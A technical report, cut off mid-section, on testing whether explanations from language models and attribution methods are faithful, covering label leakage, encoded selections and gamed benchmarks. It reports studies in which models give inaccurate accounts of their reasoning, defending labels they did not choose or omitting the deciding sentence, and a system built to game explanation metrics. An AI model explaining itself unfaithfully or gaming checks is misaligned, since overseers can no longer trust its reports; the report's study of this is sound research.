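When a language model classifies a text, a user can ask for the label and the evidence in the same prompt. This requires no gradients, mask search or extra training, and the user can request evidence for any label.

Quotations need checking, because the model may not take them from the text. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) reports that models asked for the most important words often picked words from the prompt, such as words in the label descriptions. A program can catch this by searching the text for each quotation. The wording of the request also affects the reasons a model gives. In *LEX-EC* (2026), a model classified people's personalities from their writing. With a basic request, 50.0% of 226 explanations gave purely linguistic reasons, compared with 67.7% when the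 prompt emphasised language.

### Three orders

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. An explanation can therefore influence only what comes after it. For a text x, a label y and evidence e, there are three common orders:

label first: p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

evidence first: p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

a case for every label: p(e₁ | x, 1) · … · p(e_K | x, K) · p(y | x, e₁, …, e_K)

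The first two are the factorisations that Pruthi and colleagues compared. But a language model that writes its evidence first can still read the whole text when it chooses the label, unlike the predictor in a two-part model. The third formula assumes that the model writes each case in a separate session. If it writes them all in one reply, earlier cases can influence later ones.

These are possible answers for the review from the first section, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

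| Order | Possible answer | What the evidence can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | "Positive", then "interesting movie" | Nothing, because the label comes before it |
| Evidence first | "Disappointed that it's so short", then "negative" | The label |
| A case for every label | "Interesting movie" for "positive", "disappointed that it's so short" for "negative", then "positive" | The label, through a comparison of the two cases |

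When the model writes the label before the evidence, the evidence tends to defend whichever label it wrote. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.55 and picks its label at random in proportion to the probabilities. In about 45 runs out of 100, it will write "negative" and then probably quote the complaint. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) found this pattern in a game where models picked one of ten options. Once a choice was in the transcript, later explanations matched it. Models also stick to an earlier answer more when it appears to be their own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), this bias shrank greatly when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. Someone who wants evidence for a rival label should therefore ask for it in a new session.

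Even when the model gives the label first, the request for evidence can affect the label, because the model reads the request before it answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites earlier findings that asking for explanations can make predictions worse. Reasoning models also write a long draft before the visible answer, so the label may appear only at the end of the draft even when the visible answer starts with it.

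Putting the evidence first lets it influence the label but doesn't guarantee that it will. Kumar and Talukdar argued in *NILE* (2020) that a model that has learned to explain the correct label must first work out that label. In the table, a model that quotes only the complaint has in effect chosen "negative" before writing the word. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) describes similar behaviour in models that reason before answering. On ordinary prompts, an implicit leaning towards "yes" or "no" led them to write contradictory justifications.

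### NILE and its tests

Kumar and Talukdar's own system, NILE, is an early form of the third order. Its task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another (entailment), contradicts it or does neither. It works in three steps:

1. Three copies of the language model GPT-2 each learn to write explanations for one label, from explanations that people wrote for sentence pairs with that label.
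2. For a new pair, each copy writes an explanation for its own label.
3. A second model, based on RoBERTa, reads the explanations and the sentence pair and scores the three labels.

Each generator writes an explanation even when its label is wrong. Kumar and Talukdar give the example "A dog is a cat" as an explanation for entailment. Because this is absurd, one version of the second model can count it as evidence for contradiction.

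Since the second model also receives the sentence pair, it might ignore the explanations. Kumar and Talukdar built three designs for it. The simplest scores each label using only the pair and that label's explanation, so all three labels would get the same score if it ignored the explanations. Another uses the explanations for both entailment and contradiction when it scores either of those labels, so it can count "A dog is a cat" towards contradiction. The third puts the pair and all the explanations into one sequence, which allows the model to ignore the explanations.

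Kumar and Talukdar tested the designs by removing parts of the input and by replacing the explanations with ones written for the same label but different sentence pairs. The table gives accuracy on the development data.

| Design | Full input (%) | No explanations (%) | No sentence pair (%) | Swapped explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for each explanation | 91.6 | 33.8 | 69.4 | 88.1 |
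| One sequence | 91.7 | 91.2 | 72.9 | 88.5 |
| Separate scores, trained to reject mismatched explanations | 91.3 | 33.8 | 46.1 | 35.3 |

The swap shows that the content of the explanations hardly mattered in the first design. Accuracy falls to chance without the explanations, but that drop follows from the design. Explanations for different labels tend to have different forms, and Kumar and Talukdar suspect that the model used the form to tell which label it was scoring and then judged the sentence pair directly. To prevent this, they trained the model to score the right explanation above randomly chosen ones for the same label. After that, swapping reduced accuracy almost to chance.

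The last result doesn't prove that the model follows the argument. An explanation from another pair usually mentions different people and objects, so the model could learn to reject it for being off topic. A harder test would keep the topic and change a decisive word, such as turning "a dog is an animal" into "a dog is not an animal". Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain.

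Human ratings would not have revealed the problem. Kumar and Talukdar also built a baseline that chose the label from the sentence pair alone, then showed the matching explanation. Annotators judged an average of 81.4 of its 100 explanations correct, compared with 81.4 and 82.4 for the two final versions of NILE.

A prompt that contains a text and a case for each label is most like the one-sequence design, which lost only half a percentage point when the explanations were missing. Anyone who uses the third order should therefore rerun the decision once without the cases and once with altered cases.

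### Comparing explanations with a linear classifier

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) compares the words in a language model's explanations with the words that matter to a linear classifier. DeepSeek-R1 labelled film reviews from IMDb, news articles from AG News and short descriptions from WikiOntology, and explained each label. Patil also trained logistic regression and linear support vector machines on the same datasets. In these classifiers, a word's contribution to a class is its weighted frequency in the text times its coefficient for that class. A word counts as supporting the class if its contribution is positive and contradicting it if negative.

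Coverage is the share of the strongest supporting or contradicting words that the explanation mentions. These are the results for logistic regression with up to five words of each kind:

| Dataset | Texts | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy | Supporting words mentioned, label right / wrong | Contradicting words mentioned, label right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | 70,000 | 96.9% | 51.5% / 30.2% | 12.0% / 21.1% |
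| AG News | 7,458 | 84.7% | 53.4% / 47.2% | 15.4% / 24.7% |
| IMDb | 25,000 | 96.5% | 27.7% / 21.2% | 13.0% / 19.8% |

When DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, its explanations mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones. The support vector machines showed the same pattern. Patil concludes that explanations reflect the evidence in the text and cite misleading cues more often when the label is wrong.

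That conclusion depends on which label the words support or contradict, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its account of the experiments uses the class that the linear classifier predicts. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels the Iran review "positive", while DeepSeek-R1 answers "negative" and cites "disappointed". The word then counts as contradicting the label, although it supports DeepSeek-R1's own answer. A language model that always cited words for its own label could produce the whole pattern, because it would disagree with a reasonably accurate linear classifier more often when it was wrong.

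Whatever the definition, a linear classifier cannot show what the language model used, because its coefficients, like CAR's extracts, come only from the labelled data. Patil accepts that the comparison does not measure faithfulness. Matching words also misses paraphrases. It counts words even if the explanation describes them as irrelevant, as *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) warns about its own word matching. This matters for mixed reviews, where a good explanation may mention a complaint to dismiss it.

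One of Patil's experiments tested the language model directly. On AG News, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after removal of the linear classifier's supporting words, 85.4% after random removals, and 87.7% after removal of the classifier's contradicting words. The classifier's words therefore had some effect on DeepSeek-R1. But testing the explanations requires removing the words they cited, which Patil did not do.

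### Deleting or changing the cited words

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) had two sizes of the Tulu-2 model label a text and name the most important word. They then replaced that word with a neutral marker and asked for the label again in a separate session. The table gives the share of texts whose label changed, before and after the researchers trained the models to name influential words.

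| Model | Sentiment | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | 12.0% → 30.0% | 19.9% → 45.7% | 24.8% → 19.9% |
| Tulu-2 13B | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |

The starting figures are low partly because a single word seldom decides the label. To build the training data, Doi and colleagues used occlusion to find the most influential word in each text. Deleting that word changed the 7B model's label in 34.2% of 1,000 sentiment texts, while deleting the word the model named changed it in 12.4%. With two labels, 34.2% is roughly the most that any method could score by deleting one word, so the untrained model found a decisive word in only about a third of the texts that had one.

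In other tests, the model has to change the text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit film reviews and sentence pairs as little as possible to change the label the model itself had given. Larger models succeeded much more often. On film reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its label 4.2% of the time on average, compared with 89.3% for the largest.

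One prompt from Kalyvas and colleagues resembles a request for an extract: the model first lists the words that caused its label and may then change only those. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, this raised the share of edits that fell within human-marked evidence from 42.5% to 60.2% but lowered the flip rate from 92.0% to 82.4%. They conclude that listing words first can make explanations look more human and less faithful. Their results are more mixed than that, since the flip rate fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models but was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

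A flip is also weaker evidence than a successful deletion, because the new words may have caused it. In the example prompt, a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any classifier would label the new version positive, regardless of why it labeled the original negative. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a trade-off between flipping the label and keeping the edit minimal. The edited text also needs to be classified in a fresh session, because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that leaving the first answer and the editing instruction in the context had a large effect on the new prediction.

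Testing only the words an explanation cites can't reveal what it leaves out, so tests should delete some uncited passages too. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) removed whole concepts from a medical question. The patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32 against 0.10 for the next concept, yet Claude's explanations never mentioned it. The model's own list of evidence can still save work. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful, but using them to choose which deletions and changes to try first reduced the work of a proper search by up to a factor of ten.

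*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes instead judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. Readers can easily overestimate how much an explanation helps them do this. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), explanations raised 28 participants' confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

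### A case for a rejected label

A model can also defend a choice it did not make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked fifteen models to pick the better of two replies, then told them they had picked the other one and asked why. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 first called reply A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after being told it had picked A, it praised the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

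Most models usually rejected the false choice. Nine accepted it in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4.1% to 33.0%. But their first answers, including the reasons, were still in the context. When the first answer contained only the choice, acceptance rose significantly in four models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it went from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected nearly every false choice. Wu tested preferences rather than text labels, but a label-first prompt also asks for reasons after an answer given without any. Models were also more likely to accept a false choice when their original preference was weak, which suggests that the risk is greatest for borderline texts.

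Reasons for rejecting an option can be tested too. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) gave models a question and several candidate answers with short profiles. The models often said they rejected a candidate because its profile lacked a specific fact, but the profile contained that fact in about 32% of these cases. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence that supplied it. With three models and four candidates, this made the models switch to the rejected candidate more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant after statistical correction with three other models or with six candidates. Even an irrelevant sentence could have more effect in the rejected candidate's profile than in the profile of a candidate the model hadn't mentioned, so such tests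 need to control for which profile is edited.

If a model labels the Iran review "positive" and then writes a persuasive case for "negative", the case shows that the model can find words to cite for "negative". If the quotation is accurate and holds up in context, the case also establishes the support claim. That may be enough for a reader who wants to compare the cases for the two labels. But it doesn't show that the complaint played any part in the model's decision, or that the model nearly chose "negative". The model might write an equally fluent case whether it gave "negative" a probability of 0.40 or 0.001.

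To test whether the model's output depended on the phrase "disappointed that it's so short", one can measure the probability of "negative" in a fresh session, delete the phrase, and measure again. Both prompts should leave out the model's written case for "negative", because an explanation can reveal the label it defends. If the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and deleting a neutral phrase of similar length barely changes it, the output depended on the complaint even though the model chose another label. If the probability was only 0.001 before the deletion, the written case may describe the review well, but it provides almost no information about how the model labelled it.

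## Testing whether the extract gives away the label

An extract can make its label look more probable than the full text does. In the film review with five scored words, the linear classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.525 and "positive" 0.475. Given only "dull" and "cumbersome", the top two words for "negative", it gives "negative" 0.91. Given only "clever" and "enjoyable", the top two for "positive", it gives "positive" 0.94. A reader who saw only one of these pairs would think the review was one-sided. The pair "enjoyable" and "dull" gives "negative" 0.55, which is close to the full-text probability, but asking for evidence for either label returns a different pair.

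Every word in these extracts occurs in the review and supports the extract's label. The label looks too probable because the extract leaves out the words against it. This label leakage appears as negative sufficiency, which is 0.525 − 0.91 = −0.38 for "negative" and 0.475 − 0.94 = −0.47 for "positive".

### When leakage can happen

Jethani and colleagues proved three lemmas about leakage. They write F(y | x) for the probability of label y given the full text x, and F(y | x_S) for its probability given only the words in a set S. F(y | x_S) averages over what the rest of the text might be, so it differs from the output of a classifier that reads a shortened text. Given only "dull" and "cumbersome", F(y | x_S) allows for the possibility that the review also contains "clever", while the linear classifier treats "clever" as absent.

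The table compares the two for the five-word review, assuming that the classifier's probabilities are correct and that each hidden word has a 50% chance of occurring, independently of the others.

| Words shown | "Negative" if the other words are absent | "Negative" if the other words are unknown |
|---|---|---|
| dull, cumbersome | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| clever, enjoyable | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| enjoyable, dull | 0.55 | 0.53 |
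| all five | 0.525 | 0.525 |

The extract gives away less about the label when the other words are unknown, but "dull" and "cumbersome" still make "negative" look far more probable than the full review does.

Lemma 1 concerns methods that receive the true label. There are a class-dependent method e(x, y) and a data distribution for which, at some extract length n,

E[log F(y | x_S)] > E[log F(y | x)], where S is the top n% of words under e(x, y)

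Here E is the average over texts and their true labels. The extracts then predict the labels better than the full texts do. An extract contains only words from the full text, so the advantage must come from the label that the method received.

The proof uses two features. The first, x₁, is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second, x₂, is always ½. The probability of label 1 is (x₁ + x₂)/2. The method shows the reader x₁ when x₁ favours the true label, and the uninformative x₂ otherwise. If x₁ is 0.2 and the true label is 1, that label has a probability of 0.35 given the full input, but the reader sees only x₂ and gives it a probability of 0.50.

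By Lemma 2, the inequality above never holds, whatever the data, for a method e(x) that chooses words from the text alone. The proof uses the fact that processing a text cannot add information about its label (the data processing inequality). The lemma covers attributions for the predicted label, since these depend only on the text.

Lemma 3 shows that conditioning on the predicted label ŷ can still mislead readers of particular texts. For some method e(x, ŷ), some text and some extract length,

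F(ŷ | x_S) > F(ŷ | x)

In the example behind the proof, x₁ is 1 in 80% of inputs and x₂ is 1 in half of them. The predicted class has a probability of 1.0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and 0.5 otherwise. The method shows x₁ if x₁ is 1, and x₂ otherwise. A reader who sees only that x₁ is 1 infers a probability of 0.75, which is too high if x₂ is 1 (the true value is 0.5) and too low if x₂ is 0 (the true value is 1.0). Over all inputs, the reader infers an average of 0.74 for the predicted class, but the true average is 0.70. Lemma 2 limits only the average log probability of the true label, so a method can satisfy it and still make predictions look too certain.

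Who might be misled therefore depends on which label the extract is conditioned on. If it is the true label, the extracts may predict the labels too well, leading researchers to overrate the method. Using the predicted label instead removes that inflated average, but someone reading a single extract may still become overconfident. Asking for evidence for a rival to the true label also uses the true label, and when there are only two labels, the choice of rival reveals it.

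Jethani and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hospital discharge summary that contains the phrase "pt denies chest pain". Suppose the full summary makes readmission 55% likely. "Denies" counts against readmission, so an extract for that label may omit it, and readmission may then appear 80% likely. They also imagine a clinician who starts a shift with no time to read all of a patient's notes. The model puts the risk of death at 52% and highlights evidence for that prediction. The clinician could miss passages that point the other way and would affect the patient's care.

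### Extracts that preserve the doubt

Jethani and colleagues propose distribution-aware methods, which favour words that keep the probabilities of all the labels close to their values on the full text. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p holds the label probabilities on the full text and q those on the extract, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

and it is zero when the two agree. In the five-word review, with the other words absent, the divergence is 0.50 for "dull" and "cumbersome", 0.84 for "clever" and "enjoyable", and 0.001 for "enjoyable" and "dull". No other pair has a lower value.

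Their method SHAP-KL turns this into word scores by giving each set of words S the value v(S) = −KL(F(y | x) ‖ F(y | x_S)) and computing Shapley values from it. The fitting works as in SHAP, except that v(S) replaces the output for one class and v(∅), the value of an empty extract, replaces that class's base rate. Since v covers every label, the user doesn't have to choose a class. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce the scores in a single pass.

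Jethani and colleagues expect a distribution-aware method to highlight "an appropriate ratio of positive and negative features", but SHAP-KL doesn't always do so. In the five-word review, again with removed words absent, its scores are 0.021 for "dull", 0.013 for "cumbersome", 0.009 for "horror", −0.018 for "enjoyable" and −0.024 for "clever". The top two words, "dull" and "cumbersome", are the pair that gave "negative" a probability of 0.91. The full review leans slightly towards "negative", and adding words on that side brings the probabilities closer to the full review's, on average over the subsets. A Shapley value averages over sets of all sizes, so the two words with the highest values aren't necessarily the best pair.

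Borderline texts raise another difficulty, because a small divergence can mean either that the extract contains balanced evidence or that it contains none. In this example, an empty extract gives each label 0.50, with a divergence of 0.001, about as low as the best pair's.

### Drawing an inclusion curve

An inclusion curve shows how well the highest-ranked words predict the label as the extract grows. Jethani and colleagues build it as follows:

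1. Train an evaluator, a separate model that predicts the label from texts with random sets of words masked. Check that it does about as well as the original classifier on full texts.
2. Score the words of every text in a held-out test set with the attribution method.
3. Keep the top n% of words in each text, mask the rest, and record the log probability that the evaluator gives to the true label. Use n = 0, 1, 5, 10, 15, 25, 50, 75, 85, 90, 95, 99 and 100.
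4. Average over the texts at each n, plot the averages, and draw a horizontal line at the value for full texts.
5. Compute the area under the curve, known as the iAUC. Higher is better.

The first step trains the evaluator on randomly masked texts so that it can handle incomplete ones. If it were trained on the extracts instead, it could learn to predict the label from the method's choice of which words to keep.

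If the curve rises above the horizontal line, the extracts predict the labels better than the full texts do. The cause may be leakage, or the evaluator may be better at short extracts. To estimate the second effect, one can draw the curve for a class-independent method such as SHAP-KL, which in theory cannot exceed the line. Jethani and colleagues made this comparison on heart recordings, retinal images and hospital discharge summaries. When the class-dependent methods received the true label, many of their curves rose above the line on all three datasets. The SHAP-KL curve also rose above it on the discharge summaries, but by less, so Jethani and colleagues attribute most of the excess to leakage.

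They then gave the class-dependent methods the predicted label. The classifier predicted readmission within 30 days from discharge summaries, which came from a balanced set of 5,926 and were split into 128-token segments.

| Method | Label it explains | iAUC on text | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | predicted | −0.614 | −0.620 to −0.609 |
| SHAP-S | predicted | −0.614 | −0.618 to −0.607 |
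| SHAP-KL | none | −0.618 | −0.623 to −0.613 |
| FastSHAP | predicted | −0.627 | −0.632 to −0.623 |
| FastSHAP-KL | none | −0.634 | −0.638 to −0.631 |

These results do not favour the distribution-aware methods. SHAP-KL's interval overlaps those of LIME and SHAP-S, a version of SHAP that uses the evaluator in place of the original classifier. FastSHAP-KL did worse than FastSHAP. The practical differences are small. A score of −0.614 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.541 for the true label, and −0.618 to 0.539.

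Distribution-aware methods did better on two image datasets. FastSHAP-KL came first on retinal images with five classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs with ten classes, SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461. In theory, the class-independent method with the highest possible iAUC is distribution-aware, but SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL do not optimise the iAUC directly. The text results also don't show that LIME is safe for individual readers, because the iAUC is an average and can hide the overconfidence described in Lemma 3. Detecting that overconfidence requires comparing the probability of the predicted label on each extract with its probability on the full text.

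A single ranking of words also restricts which extracts are possible. Suppose two words together predict the label perfectly but predict it poorly on their own, while a third word alone predicts it almost perfectly. The best one-word extract is the third word, and the best two-word extract is the other two. No single ranking can produce both extracts, which is why Jethani and colleagues warn against calling the top-scoring words the most predictive ones.

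### When one-sided evidence is useful

Jethani and colleagues defend class-dependent methods for users who want to know what raises or lowers the probability of one fixed class across all inputs. Their example is a model that predicts which molecules inhibit a bacterium. A chemist designing such a molecule wants to know which parts favour inhibition, and evidence for the opposite outcome would be less useful. A hospital that asks about readmission in every summary has a similar need. The inclusion curve scores the true label of each text, so it is not designed to evaluate explanations for one fixed class. Jethani and colleagues say that the best way to evaluate them remains an open question.

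They advise users who want to judge an individual case to read the explanations for all the classes. In the five-word review, the two extracts together contain four of the five words and show both sides. They concede that users then have to combine the explanations themselves, which is a heavy and perhaps unrealistic burden. Reading every explanation is impossible in hospital coding, where there are thousands of codes.

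### Selections that carry a code

Leakage comes from omitting evidence against a label. In encoding, the choice of words carries information about the label, as when a degenerate selector signals the label with commas and full stops. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that training a selector and a predictor together can make encoding the best strategy. If the features fully determine the label and there are at least as many features as classes, a model penalised for the length of its extract will select at most one feature. The selector works out the class, and the position of the feature it selects identifies that class for the predictor.

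They demonstrated this with L2X, a two-part method, on images of handwritten digits. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits from a single pixel per image. They gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, an evaluator that, like the one behind the inclusion curve, was trained on random masks. EVAL-X could not have learned L2X's code from that training, and its accuracy was 11.4%, close to guessing among ten digits. They also built REAL-X, whose predictor trains on random masks so that it cannot adapt to the selector. REAL-X's own accuracy was 93.8%, and EVAL-X's accuracy on REAL-X's selections was 86.7%.

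A selector can also omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, heart imaging helps predict the risk of death if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. A selector can read the troponin result and pass on only the relevant image. The predictor then infers the result from which image it receives, so the explanation leaves out a test that influenced every prediction. The first proof of this assumed that the data follow a decision tree with different features in each branch. *Hide&Seek* (2026) relaxes this assumption and finds that L2X and another method, INVASE, can still leak information.

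Codes can be hard to spot in text. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which an ordinary classifier first reads the whole review. The selector then passes on the first word if the prediction is "positive" and the first two words if it is "negative". A second classifier learns to recover the prediction from the number of words. The model should be as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but its extracts are useless. In a disguised version, the selector passes on the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the prediction. These extracts look sensible, but the first classifier still makes the decision.

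Zheng and colleagues also tested two trained models by replacing single words with synonyms. Among replacements that left the prediction unchanged, 33.5% changed the extract in one model and 22.6% in the other. In the less stable model, more than 70% of the changes affected words other than the replaced one. Graduate students tried to match extracts to the original and altered sentences and were right in 45 of 80 cases, about what guessing would give. People would therefore struggle to notice if a selector used a code, though instability doesn't prove that it does.

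### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general test. Let v be a set of positions in the text, a the words at those positions, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the method selects exactly v and 0 otherwise. The method encodes if, for some extracts that actually occur, the label y depends on E_v even after one knows that x_v = a. Two conditions must both hold:

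- P(E_v = 1 | x_v = a) < 1, so the words alone don't guarantee that the method selects them.
- P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 0), so knowing whether the method selected them changes the probability of the label.

A method that chose between two words by tossing a coin would meet the first condition but not the second.

An extract can leak without encoding, as the five-word review shows. If only "dull" and "cumbersome" are known, the probability of "negative" is 0.73, compared with 0.525 for the full review. Suppose a method always returns the top two words for "negative". Its extract leaks because 0.73 is higher than 0.525, but it does not encode, because the method selects this pair whenever both words occur and so the selection adds no information. Now suppose the method explains the predicted label instead. If the review also contained "clever" and "enjoyable" but not "horror",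 the classifier would predict "positive" and the method would select "clever" and "enjoyable". Selecting "dull" and "cumbersome" rules that case out and raises the probability of "negative" to 0.78, so this extract both leaks and encodes.

The definition treats the selection as a function of the text, so it covers extracts for a fixed label or for the predicted label. Puli and colleagues leave methods that receive the true label to future work.

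They also found that EVAL-X can rank an encoding method above one that doesn't encode. Take three fair coins, a, b and c. The label matches a 90% of the time when c is 1, and matches b 90% of the time when c is 0. A method that shows only a when c is 1 and only b when c is 0 is encoding, because its choice of coin reveals c. It gets an average log probability of −0.44, while a method that always shows only c gets −0.69. Only methods that don't encode can reach the best possible EVAL-X score, but a limit on the length of the extract can make that score unreachable.

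Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · (average mutual information between E_v and y, given the selected words)

The mutual information is zero only if the method doesn't encode. With a large enough α, every encoding method scores below every method that doesn't encode. The experiments used α = 20. For two equally common labels, guessing from the label frequencies scores −0.69, and a score below that indicates encoding if the estimates are accurate.

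REAL-X failed this test when it could select only one feature or image patch. It left out the deciding feature for at least 80% of inputs in a simulation, and every time on composite pictures of cats and dogs. Training the predictor on random masks evidently doesn't prevent all encoding. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives conditions that guarantee no leakage, shows that existing methods don't meet them, and presents a method, SUWR, with a proof that it does.

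### A language model that hides the deciding sentence

Puli and colleagues applied STRIPE-X to explanations from the language model Llama 3. They used a template to build short reviews that began with a sentence such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow." A second sentence either confirmed the first or told the reader to reverse the adjectives. The model had to predict the sentiment towards the movie and select every word it had based that prediction on.

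In this example, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When the second sentence reversed the adjectives, it selected only "resplendent". In more than 70% of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film and omitted the sentence that determined which one applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69. The omissions are more informative than the size of this shortfall, which depends partly on the choice of α.

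The model chose the right adjective, and many people would accept it as evidence. But a reader who saw only "hollow" would not know that another sentence could have changed which label the word supported. The "negative" extract from the comedy review also left out its context. The experiment covers one model and an artificial template, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary reviews.

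The mutual information is also hard to estimate on ordinary reviews. Puli and colleagues used the five most common selections, which are easy to find when reviews follow a template, but in long reviews hardly any selection would occur twice. A rough substitute is to keep the selected words, edit an unselected passage, and run the model again. If both the label and the selection change, the original extract probably omitted something that determines how to read it.

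### Gaming the benchmark scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how comprehensiveness and sufficiency could stop being useful measures once people optimise for them. They trained a detector to recognise whether an input is an original text, an extract for some label, or a text with such an extract removed. The system sends original texts to the ordinary classifier. It gives the extract's label a probability of 1 when the input is the extract, and 0 when the input is the text without it.

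They tested the trick on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the extract. Classification F1 stayed at 92.4. The table reverses the sign of their sufficiency scores so that lower is better, as in the rest of this report.

| Word scores | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
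| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

Random words scored higher on comprehensiveness with the detector than LIME did without it. Sufficiency changed less because the classifier was already confident on most extracts. Hsia and colleagues built this system to cheat, so the experiment doesn't suggest that published scores are inflated. But it shows that a system's response to texts with words removed can change completely while its predictions on real texts stay the same. Comparing comprehensiveness across classifiers is therefore risky.

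EVAL-X was also easy to game, with a method much closer to ordinary class-conditioned extraction. Hsia and colleagues took only the predicted label from the classifier and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator's accuracy was 61.5% with one word, 83.7% with ten and 92.4% with a hundred, compared with 92.5% for the classifier on full reviews. They counted a drop of more than 10% as a sign of encoding, so extracts of ten or more words passed.

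"Horror" could easily be among such words, whether or not the classifier relies on it. So a good EVAL-X score can rule out a crude code for the label, such as one pixel per digit, but it can't show that the classifier relies on the extracted words.

### Checklist

These checks need a record, made beforehand, of which label the method received. The probability checks also need an evaluator trained on random masks, and random extracts of the same length for comparison.

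| Check | Result | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the label's probability on the extract and on the full text | Much higher on the extract | The extract leaks. Use it to find support for the label, but not to judge how probable the label is. |
| | About the same | The extract preserves the label's probability for this text. If the text is borderline, check that an empty extract doesn't do equally well. |
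| Draw an inclusion curve with the true label | Further above the full-text line than a class-independent method | The method probably leaks, so its score overstates how useful its extracts are. |
| Draw an inclusion curve with the predicted label | At or below the line | There is no sign of leakage on average. Individual extracts may still be overconfident. |
| Compare a two-part model's accuracy with the evaluator's on the same extracts | The evaluator does much worse | The predictor is probably reading a code. Do not treat the words as its evidence. |
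| | The two are similar | A crude code is unlikely, but the selector may still choose words to fit a label it has already predicted. |
| Edit unselected passages and run the method again | The label and the selection both change | The extract probably omits a passage that determines how to read it. Show that passage too. |
| | Neither changes | These edits revealed no hidden influence. Others might. |
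| Compare comprehensiveness or sufficiency between methods | One method scores better on the same classifier | The classifier responds more strongly to that method's selections. Scores from different classifiers don't support this comparison. |

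## Testing what the classifier relies on

The leakage checks do not show whether the classifier relies on the extracted words, or whether it also relies on others. In the five-word review, the two-word extract for "negative" is "dull" and "cumbersome". Yet deleting only "horror", which is not in the extract, changes the prediction to positive, with a probability of 0.62.

| Words deleted | Score | Probability of "negative" | Fall in that probability |
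|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.1 | 0.525 | – |
| horror | +0.5 | 0.378 | 0.147 |
| cumbersome | +0.8 | 0.310 | 0.215 |
| dull | +1.3 | 0.214 | 0.311 |
| dull and cumbersome | +2.2 | 0.100 | 0.425 |

Deleting only "dull" or only "cumbersome" also flips the label. The classifier predicts "negative" because the three words together narrowly outweigh "clever" and "enjoyable", so no single word accounts for the prediction by itself.

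A three-word extract for "negative" would include "horror", and a reader could see that the classifier treats a genre word as a sign of a bad review. A two-word extract would leave "horror" out, so the reader wouldn't learn this, even though the classifier relies on the word just as much. This correlation comes from the training data, but in a two-part model the selector can also create a link between a word and a label that the data do not contain.

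*D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) named these two sources of correlation. Feature correlation comes from the data, and mask correlation comes from the selector, as in degeneration. In the paper's example of feature correlation, half of all beers come from a good brand. Reviewers praise the taste of 90% of those beers and 10% of the others, and the same rates apply to smell. The smell label matches the comments on smell 90% of the time. A review that praises the taste then has a 76% chance of a positive smell label, although the label depends only on the comments about smell. Better training data can remove a feature correlation but may not affect a mask correlation.

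### Running a deletion test

A deletion test measures how the classifier's output changes when words disappear:

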